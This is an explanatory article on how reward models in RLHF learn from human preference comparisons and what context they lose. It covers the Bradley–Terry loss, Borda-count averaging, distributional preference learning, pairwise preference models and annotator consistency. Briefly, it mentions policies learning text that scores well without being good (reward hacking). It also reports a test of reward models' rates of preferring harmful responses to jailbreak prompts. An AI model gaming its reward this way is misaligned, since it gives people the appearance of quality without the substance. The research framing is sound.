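# Preference snapshots in reward modelling: what a learned reward keeps of a human judgement and what it loses

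## What is a reward model, and what does it record of a human judgement?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's response with a single number representing how much people would prefer that response to others. Developers train it on a dataset of choices made by people who read two responses to the same request and picked one. They then use the model's scores to train another AI system, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

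RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success, such as explaining something clearly or striking a kind tone. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Nathan Lambert says the intuition behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the dataset leaves out most of the situation in which a person chose one answer over another.

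### From a choice to a trained system

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI began with GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but did not reliably follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

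For each prompt (the text that a user submits), a contractor then ranked between four and nine responses. Each ranking produced many pairwise comparisons, from six for four responses to 36 for nine. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Other projects show only two responses and ask for one choice, which yields the same kind of data.

OpenAI then took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained this reward model to score preferred responses above rejected ones. In the final step, the policy generated responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step used no new human labels. A penalty kept the policy close to the model it had started from, because a policy that changes too much can learn to produce text that scores well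 but isn't good.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives the modern form from the original one. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as exp(r), where r is a score that can take any value, the chance becomes:

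P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With natural logarithms, the loss for a pair is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

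Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted choice. The added constant can even vary between prompts, because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt. The loss therefore gives no reason to think that a response scoring 3 on one question is better than a response scoring 1 on another. OpenAI had to set the zero point by shifting the scores so that example answers written by its contractors averaged 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise warns that score differences predict choices, but the score itself has no probabilistic meaning. Lambert points out that the winning response can also be wrong, since a comparison has a winner even when both responses are wrong.

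### What the record contains

In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, an annotator compares the answer "Paris" with a longer one that adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer answer, which is a sensible choice for a curious reader, but someone filling in a form would want only the one word.

The record of a judgement usually contains the prompt, the two responses and a mark showing which one the person chose. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a tie, used in Anthropic's early work. Developers commonly reduce these answers to chosen and rejected before training. Meta used preference strength for its Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin from the score gap in the loss, so that clear preferences would produce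 wider gaps. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished at scale.

A reward model is often trained on only part of the information recorded when people judge responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a project in which contractors rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it gave harmful advice. The reward model's loss uses none of these ratings or answers. OpenAI also encouraged contractors to mark ties between responses of similar quality, but dropped the ties before training.

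The loss also has no term for who judged, when, or what the response was for. InstructGPT's contractors were not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user intended and could not see where a response would be used. For a while OpenAI asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

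The record also omits the contractors' instructions, which changed during the project. While labelling the training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A helpful but slightly inaccurate answer could therefore win under one set of instructions and lose under the other, and the two records would differ only in which response was marked as preferred.

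An instruction to labellers can affect the trained system even if the preference data does not record it. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspected that this came from their instruction to contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. Contractors may have favoured hedged answers, which the reward model then scored highly even where the answer was plain. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it is plausible that an instruction meant for particular cases produced a general tendency to hedge.

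Preference data usually doesn't record the annotator's knowledge or reasons either. The hidden context of a judgement is everything that influenced the judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input.

Despite these limits, OpenAI found that RLHF made its models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in model size did. But it also measured helpfulness mainly by contractors' preferences, so the result is little evidence of what a fuller record would have added. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, far above chance. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data don't show which ones other contractors would have labelled differently.

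### A 75 to 25 split

Suppose that 100 judgements of the Paris answers do exist. Call the longer answer A and the one-word answer B, and let A win 75 times. The total loss is then −75 log σ(d) − 25 log σ(−d), where d is A's score minus B's. It reaches its lowest point where σ(d) = 0.75, and solving for d gives the logarithm of the odds:

d = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

At least three different situations can produce a reward gap of 1.10, and we can't tell from the gap alone which one occurred. Three quarters of people might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. Everyone might waver, with each person picking A three times in four. Or opinion might have shifted, so that nine in ten people chose A one week and six in ten the next, with equal numbers asked each week.

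Extra information could separate these cases. If the developers asked the same people again, those with settled tastes would always repeat their choice, while those who waver independently each time would repeat it 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Dating the choices would reveal the change between weeks, since the earlier week gives a gap of ln 9, about 2.20, and the later one a gap of ln 1.5, about 0.41. The difference matters to developers because settled disagreement is a reason to give different people different answers, wavering suggests that either answer will do, and a shift in opinion is a reason to collect newer data.

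Real datasets make the problem harder, because a pair with a single label can't show how people would split. If the model trained on that pair alone, widening the gap between the two responses' scores would always lower the loss. Gaps stay moderate because the same weights have to score thousands of other pairs, and because developers stop training early. OpenAI went through its comparisons only once, having found that further passes made the model fit them too closely. A predicted 75% is therefore usually pooled over many similar prompts, and over whatever mix of people, weeks and purposes produced their labels.

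The policy does not reproduce the three-to-one split in judgements between A and B either. RLHF typically maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from its starting model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At the exact optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / β). A score gap of ln 3 therefore multiplies the starting odds of A against B by 3 to the power 1/β, which is 3 if β is 1 and 59,049 if β is 0.1. OpenAI set β to 0.02, which would give 3 to the power 50. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, but it still pushes the policy towards A.

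The same optimum lets developers train a policy without a separate reward model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives direct preference optimisation (DPO) from it. Rearranged, the formula gives a response's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the scores of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, so developers can put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train directly on the pairs. DPO still learns from the same preference records, so it also lacks whatever they omit about the human judgement.

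### The preference snapshot

A preference snapshot is a fixed set of recorded judgements, made by particular people at a particular time in particular circumstances, that a reward model treats as people's preferences in general. The phrase is descriptive and has no single founding paper. Relevant work is spread across machine learning, psychology, survey research and voting theory.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) come close to stating the general problem in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, which lists premises that RLHF takes from older fields or adopts in practice without argument. One is that a reward function is still a sound training target even though preferences change over time and between contexts. "Snapshot" is a convenient word for what this premise leaves out, and it covers three ways in which the judgements are fixed.

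A preference label does not change after the annotator records it, while developers, in Lambert's summary, "collect a label, train on it later repeatedly". Lambert and colleagues also note that a person's preferences may shift during a long labelling session, although training treats the examples as independent of one another.

The recorded judgements also come from particular circumstances. InstructGPT's contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, were paid to work on other people's questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that the models were aligned to preferences that this setting had helped to form. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether choices made at work carry over to the people who later use the system.

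The recorded judgements also depend on how the question was put. An annotator who sees no difference between two answers can register a tie on a five-point scale but must pick a side on an eight-point one. Ranking nine responses is a different task from choosing between two, and annotators told to put truthfulness first are making a different judgement from those told to put helpfulness first.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem may not fix the others. Collecting new labels every month would keep a dataset current, but if the same workforce produced them under the same instructions, the labels would repeat any effects of that workforce and those instructions. It would still take an experiment to find out whether one person would give the same answer when asked the same question again under the same conditions.

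### Where reward models stand in 2026

RLHF is no longer the only kind of reinforcement learning developers use on language models. Lambert's RLHF Book divides the work after a model's initial training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, and requires no human judgement.

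Human preferences are still used where no verifier can check the output. *StoryAlign* (2026) contrasts mathematics and programming with writing, which has no standard solution. For creative writing, it cites a 2025 dataset of 43,827 human-labelled pairs gathered from Reddit. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also starts from the lack of a verifier for open-ended writing, but it learns its reward from expert-written texts.

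Written rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade a response, have become a common alternative to a bare score. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that the field has shifted from Bradley–Terry scores towards generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, several months later, still calls the Bradley–Terry formulation dominant, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes it as the typical choice.

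Many of the newer designs still learn from the old preference records, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to for what a reward retains of a judgement. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), each training example is a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. One model writes a rubric for the prompt, a second uses it to choose between the responses, and the verdict earns a reward if it matches the label. *C2* (2026) also derives its rubrics from binary preferences alone. Such a rubric is a guess at reasons that the annotators never wrote down. It may be a good guess, and people can at least read it and object to it. But a match with the label cannot show that the annotator chose for those reasons.

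Other systems combine human judgements with machine judgements or replace human judgements with machine ones. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a reward model for stories on human labels and on pairs where several language models agreed, then uses it to train a story writer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each response against a rubric, and the grader is trained on the median score for each criterion, so this stage uses no human comparisons.

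Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

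## What does a reward model learn when the context of a judgement is missing?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whose writings on value judgements include *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), called a judgement basic if it is "supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances", and non-basic otherwise. Almost everyone who believes "It is better to cycle to work than to drive" would not apply it in a snowstorm, so for them it is non-basic.

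In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to the questions annotators answer and argue that many, perhaps most, require non-basic judgements. The better answer may depend on the user's education if the question is technical, on whether the user is a doctor if it is medical, and on where the user lives if it is about etiquette. The choice between the two Paris answers is also non-basic, because it reverses when the user is filling in a form.

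Pitis and colleagues give examples but no count, and Sen's definition is so strict that hardly any labelling question would meet it. For a reward model, it is more useful to ask only whether the circumstances that would reverse the judgement occur among the people who will use the system. An answer with the right date is better than one with the wrong date for nearly every user, but whether a more detailed answer is better depends on the user.

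Pitis and colleagues also cite studies in which two annotators agreed on only about 65% of comparisons, and suggest that unstated context partly explains the disagreement. Carelessness would also lower agreement, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the disagreement comes from missing context. But an annotator who assumes the user is a beginner and chooses accordingly has made no mistake. The problem is that the reward model is then trained on the choice without the assumption behind it.

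Lambert and colleagues explain why the method does not naturally accommodate such assumptions. Reinforcement learning was developed around control problems, where designers expect the same action in the same state to return the same reward. A developer who fits a reward model to non-basic judgements has to give a response a single reward, even though it should receive different rewards under different assumptions.

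### A utility that depends on something unseen

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, put the problem into mathematical form. The usual theory gives each response a a utility u(a), meaning how good it is, and treats human choices as noisy readings of that utility. They write u(a, z) instead, where z is the hidden context of the judgement. Contexts occur with certain frequencies, and in each one the person picks the response with the higher utility. Across the whole dataset, then:

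P(a preferred to b) = the share of contexts z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting as half

The reward model must give each response a single score r(a), whatever the context was.

The missing context z can be many things. It may be the annotator, since developers pool the choices of people with different tastes. It may be the criterion, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where people compared responses for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in another. It may be a fact available to the human but not to the model, and Siththaranjan and colleagues give the day of the week and the month as examples. It may also be human error. We can model a tired annotator as adding a random amount to the true value of each response before comparing them. If those amounts follow a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

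Because z can stand for anything, some definition of z will account for any pattern of inconsistent choices, and the formula alone does not determine which definition is right. However, we can use the formula to describe in general what training does with the inconsistency.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose chatbot helps American school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers come from high-income families. Most of the feedback then favours other content, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gain slightly from shorter answers, while students who can't otherwise afford college lose information they badly need. This happens even though no customer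 gave a wrong answer, because the dataset doesn't record family income.

### How training averages over contexts

The main theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* is that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each ballot ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival placed below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an equivalent version on a scale from 0 to 1, in which a response's Borda count is its chance of winning a comparison, averaged over all the responses in the set. A comparison with itself counts as one half.

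The proof starts from the point where the training loss is lowest. Consider how the loss changes as we move the score of a single response a. If the model predicts fewer wins for a than a really gets, raising r(a) lowers the loss, and if it predicts too many, lowering r(a) does. At the minimum neither change helps, so the two totals must match. Dividing both by the number of responses gives:

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b) = Borda count of a

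The left-hand side is the same function of r(a) for every response, because each response is compared with the same set of responses, and it increases with r(a) because σ is increasing. So a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, and vice versa. The theorem determines only the order of the scores, so the gaps between them can differ in size from the gaps between Borda counts.

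If a response wins every comparison, the loss has no minimum, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the square of each score. This adds a term to the left-hand side, but the term also rises with r(a), so the order does not change.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite set of responses from which developers draw pairs uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions. Most pairs have one label, the responses come from whatever systems the developers were running, and the same network weights must score every response. The theorem therefore describes what training would approach under favourable conditions, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove the effect. The link between Bradley–Terry fitting and Borda count is older. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit similar results to a 2014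 paper by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal, which does not cover hidden context.

### Experts, beginners and a third answer

To see how the averaging works, suppose people ask how to find out what is filling up their disk, and a system can give three answers. Answer A is a one-line command, B is the same command with an explanation, and C is a slow, step-by-step guide through the menus. Six in ten annotators are experts and the rest are beginners.

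| Answer | Utility for experts (60%) | Utility for beginners (40%) | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: command only | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| B: command with explanation | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| C: tour of the menus | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

If the developers compare only A and B, every expert picks A and every beginner picks B, so A wins 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. But the experts only slightly prefer A, while A is useless to the beginners, so the average value across everyone is 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A.

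Now the set also includes C. A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C every time. Counting each answer's comparison with itself as one half, the Borda count of A is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.57, and that of B is (0.5 + 0.4 + 1) / 3, or 0.63. The reward model now ranks B above A, although the same 60% of people still prefer A to B.

C puts B ahead of A because beginners rank it below B but above A. Their comparisons with C therefore add 0.4 to B's total and nothing to A's, which outweighs A's lead of 0.2 from its direct comparison with B. Experts rank C below both, so their comparisons add the same amount to each total. If everyone had ranked C last, A would have stayed ahead.

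If we set the zero point at A and leave out the penalty, the scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 40% do. It predicts that A beats C 78% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time, against true figures of 60% and 100%. Each answer's average win rate is exactly right, but all three pairwise predictions are wrong because one number per answer isn't enough to reproduce the three percentages. These scores are the ones that minimise the loss.

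In this case the extra answer moved the learned order towards expected utility, but it could also have moved it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example in which this happens. Response a is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, response b is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and response c is always worth 2. The expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair the majority picks the response with the higher expected utility. However, the Borda counts are 0.57 for a and 0.60 for b, because b beats c in 90% of contexts and a beats c in only 60%. The learned reward therefore ranks b first, even though the majority prefers a to b and a has the higher expected utility.

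Borda count also gives voters a reason to lie, a problem from voting theory that Siththaranjan and colleagues apply to annotation. The experts in the disk example could put A back in first place by pretending to prefer C to B. B would then beat C only among beginners, its Borda count would drop to 0.43, and A would lead with 0.57, ahead of C on 0.50. This would take a coordinated group that knew which answers were in the set and cared about the result. Contractors who label strangers' questions have little reason to do this, but the risk is greater when a company collects feedback from its own customers, as in the Pell Grant story.

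### When the learned order can be trusted

Expected utility is only one possible standard, and it assumes that an expert's 0.9 and a beginner's 1.0 lie on the same scale. The table above depends on the same assumption, though it was not stated there. Expected utility is still a useful reference point, because a developer who reads reward scores as a measure of how much good a response does on average is treating them as expected utilities.

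Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this reading gives the right order under certain conditions. The learned order matches the order of expected utilities if the context shifts each response's utility around its average independently of the other responses and with the same distribution. That distribution must also put some weight near zero, as normal and uniform distributions do. Ordinary tiredness or inattention might meet these requirements if it blurs every response to the same degree. The experts and beginners don't, since changing the reader moves A by a full point and B by a tenth of one.

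Outside that condition, a better algorithm can't fix the problem, as a second pair of examples from the same paper shows. In both examples, response a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In the other population, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations choose b exactly half the time. The choices alone can't distinguish the two populations, so any rule that ranks b correctly for one ranks it wrongly for the other, however many choices it uses. Numerical ratings avoid this limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting such ratings by least squares recovers the expected utility of each response, provided that people's ratings equal their utilities.

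They also give a formula that makes the difference between the two standards clearer. The Borda count of a response equals its percentile among all the responses in each context, averaged over contexts. In the disk example, A's percentile is 0.83 among experts and 0.17 among beginners, and the weighted average is 0.57, as before. Expected utility averages the utilities instead of the percentiles.

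A percentile has a maximum and a minimum. Information about a grant that decides whether a student can go to college may be worth a hundred times as much as any other response, but it can only rank first. If utilities in each context follow a roughly normal distribution, the percentile curve flattens at both ends, so Borda count gives very good and very bad outcomes less weight than expected utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as only partly a defect. They note that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and a capped score offers some protection against that.

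### Predicting a spread of scores

Since the choices do not contain the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a model should at least detect where context matters. In distributional preference learning (DPL), the model gives each response a range of possible utilities with a probability for each. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a normal distribution. For a pair in which the annotator chose a over b, its loss is:

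loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has the same role as σ in Bradley–Terry. The larger the two standard deviations, the closer the predicted choice probability is to 50%. The other version, called categorical, learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utility values.

The spread in DPL is meant to capture disagreement between contexts, which would remain even with unlimited data. This differs from a model's ordinary uncertainty, which comes from having seen few examples of a topic and would shrink with more data.

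The researchers first tried the method on an artificial problem in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. Options from 0.8 upwards had a utility of either twice their number or zero, depending on a coin toss hidden from the model, so every option's expected utility equalled its number. An ordinary reward model trained on comparisons closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. The Borda count ranks option 0.7, which scores 0.8, above option 0.9, which scores 0.5, even though option 0.9 has the higher expected utility. DPL gave wide spreads to the options affected by the coin toss.

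They then turned to HH-RLHF, whose two halves follow different criteria. A model trained on both halves together isn't given the criterion behind each label. At first this caused less trouble than expected, because the prompts indicated which criterion applied. Most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent requests, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the models learned to judge each kind of prompt by its own criterion. To hide the context, the researchers picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel them by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the humans, it agreed with their labels 63% of the time.

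Two tests then evaluated the reward models, which were all built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The first used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model scored the harmful response higher. The second test measured how often the model's scores matched human choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

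| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

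The cautious rows score each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. Instructions for cutting down a stop sign, for instance, are excellent by the helpfulness labels and terrible by the harmlessness labels, so their distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low. A polite refusal has a lower mean but a narrower spread, so it scores higher under the cautious rule.

The table shows that predicting a spread improved safety only when the developers applied the cautious rule. Without the rule, both DPL models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. When the developers applied it, the categorical model chose the harmful response in 25 of the 187 pairs, against 47 for the standard model, but lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The test set was small. The researchers also did not train a chatbot against these reward models, so it is unknown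 whether the gain would survive that training.

DPL also yields a summary figure for a whole dataset. Called r², it is the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves account for, with the remainder put down to hidden context:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

For the version with a mean and deviation, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, compared with 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the categorical version. Both versions detected the mixing without any information about it. But they gave different values for the same helpfulness data, so a developer can't use r² to measure what share of the variation in a dataset comes from context. It is better suited to comparing datasets with the same version of the method.

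Part of the difficulty may come from the loss, which treats the utilities of the two responses as separate random draws even though one person in one context judges both. Given the true spreads of A and B in the disk example, DPL's formula would predict that A wins 48% of the time, but A actually wins 60%. Training would have to produce different spreads to match the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish the conditions under which DPL recovers the true distribution.

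Pitis and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a distributional model leaves the context implicit, so it can't settle a comparison whose answer depends on that context. For the disk question, a perfect version of DPL would assign a wide spread to A and a narrow one to B. This is a useful warning, and a developer who read the flagged answers might guess that expertise was the cause. But the model can't give A to experts and B to beginners. It can only apply one rule to everybody, and the cautious rule would give everybody B.

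Caution also suited the jailbreak test unusually well because the low end of the distribution represented harm. In other cases, it may reflect only a minority's dislike of a joke or a blunt tone. A developer who applied the same rule to those responses would train a system to avoid anything that some group of annotators disliked. Pitis and colleagues prefer to state or infer the context before judging the responses.

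### How rewards depend on the responses compared

The third answer in the disk example changed the learned order of the other two. In real projects, nobody chooses such answers with this effect in mind; they are whatever the language model produced when the developers collected the comparisons. Each response's score depends on the responses it was compared with, so these are another fixed circumstance of a preference snapshot, along with the people, the time and the wording of the question.

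Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) work out the general rule in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same language model, Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data matches each response's average win rate against that model's responses, weighted by how often they occur. If all responses are equally common, this average is the Borda count.

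In the disk example, the rule implies that changing the share of C can change which answer the reward model ranks first, even if the annotators and their opinions stay the same. B's weighted average exceeds A's by 0.4 times the share of C, minus 0.1 times the combined share of A and B. The two averages are equal when C, the tour of the menus, makes up a fifth of the answers sampled from the language model. The reward model ranks B first above that share and A first below it.

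Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence appears whenever Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce the true choice probabilities exactly. In every such case, some other way of sampling the same responses gives different score gaps. If the scores can reproduce the probabilities exactly, the sampling makes no difference in the limit of unlimited data. Hidden context is a common reason why scores can't reproduce the probabilities, as happened for all three pairs in the example.

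Their alternative is a pairwise preference model, which takes the prompt and two responses together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. It doesn't have to compress a response into a single score. For the disk question it would store three facts: A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. None of these changes if C becomes rarer. Siththaranjan and colleagues note in an appendix that a developer can use such probabilities to calculate Borda counts, majority winners or the results of several other voting rules, and so can change the rule without collecting or learning the preferences again.

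A pairwise model can also represent preferences that form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom has a consistent ranking of three responses. Two of the three people prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would give all three responses the same score and predict an even split for every pair, although the true split is two to one.

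Munos and colleagues see a practical benefit in pairwise models when developers work in rounds, collecting comparisons, training the policy, and then collecting more comparisons on the new policy's responses. Each round changes the alternatives a response is judged against, so an old reward model becomes less accurate and, in their view, needs complete relearning. A pairwise model could be kept and extended with the new comparisons.

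They claim strict independence from the sampling only for a model that can represent any set of probabilities and is trained on unlimited data, and only for responses that the sampling can produce. With finite data, the model will be more accurate where it has seen more comparisons, so the choice of responses to compare still matters. For real systems, they expect only that pairwise models will depend significantly less on which policy generated the data.

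Their experiment doesn't test that expectation. They trained several systems to summarise Reddit posts and had a large language model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries. One version of their method beat a standard RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. But they say the two approaches are hard to compare fairly, since one uses a preference model and the other a reward model, and that they did not set out to show either is superior. Measuring the dependence would require training both kinds of model on comparisons drawn from two different policies and checking how much each one changed.

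A pairwise model must also lead to a policy. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats head-to-head. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, the equilibrium for the disk question is always to give answer A, because A wins 60% of the time against each of the others. How often C appears no longer affects the result. But beginners now always get an answer that is worth nothing to them, whereas the Borda ranking, which depended on an accident of sampling, would have given them B.

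The pairwise model still averages over experts and non-experts, as the reward model does. It gives A a 60% chance of being preferred to B because 60% of the annotators are experts. If the next group of annotators contained 45% experts, the figure for the same two answers would be 45%, and nothing in the model's inputs would account for the change.

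## Would the same person give the same judgement again?

The experts and beginners in the disk example knew what they wanted and would each have given the same answer every time, but real annotators may not. Someone who has never thought about how a chatbot should discuss slavery still has to score its reply, and might choose a different score an hour later. The preference snapshot usually contains only one of those scores.

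Test–retest agreement measures how often the same person gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. Political scientists and psychologists studied it long before RLHF, and their work explains why agreement might be low.

### Why an answer may not report a preference

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in interviews two years apart. On several issues, the correlation between interviews was low. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people held firm views while many others answered more or less at random. An answer from someone with no view on the question is called a non-attitude.

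People answer questions they have no opinion on to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, according to the survey research that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply to RLHF in *Position*. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. Preference data rarely has an equivalent. Even a tie expresses the opinion that the two responses are about equally good.

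Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that the form of a question can reverse a preference. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a lower chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. No single ranking of the bets can explain both answers. An annotator might likewise choose response A over response B, yet give B the higher score when rating them separately.

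Wording can have a similar effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most chose the certain option over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people, but most chose the gamble when the same option was described as 400 people dying.

Slovic drew such findings together in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often have no complete ranking in mind, so they assemble a preference while answering, from whatever considerations are salient. A constructed preference contains more information than a non-attitude because it reflects things the person cares about. But the person may think of other considerations when asked a different question or at a different time.

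None of these studies involved chatbots, and comparing two concrete responses may be easier than stating a view on housing policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect judgements about harm, politics or emotional support to be less stable.

### Comparing a person's scores for similar items

Few preference datasets contain two judgements of the same item by the same person, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two in which they could compare a person's scores for similar items. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes the first, PRISM, in which 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which 100 people scored the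 harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They then compared prompts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. They treated two prompts as similar if this was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within a person.

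| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share | Share for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

These figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the person scored two different responses, which may have deserved different scores.

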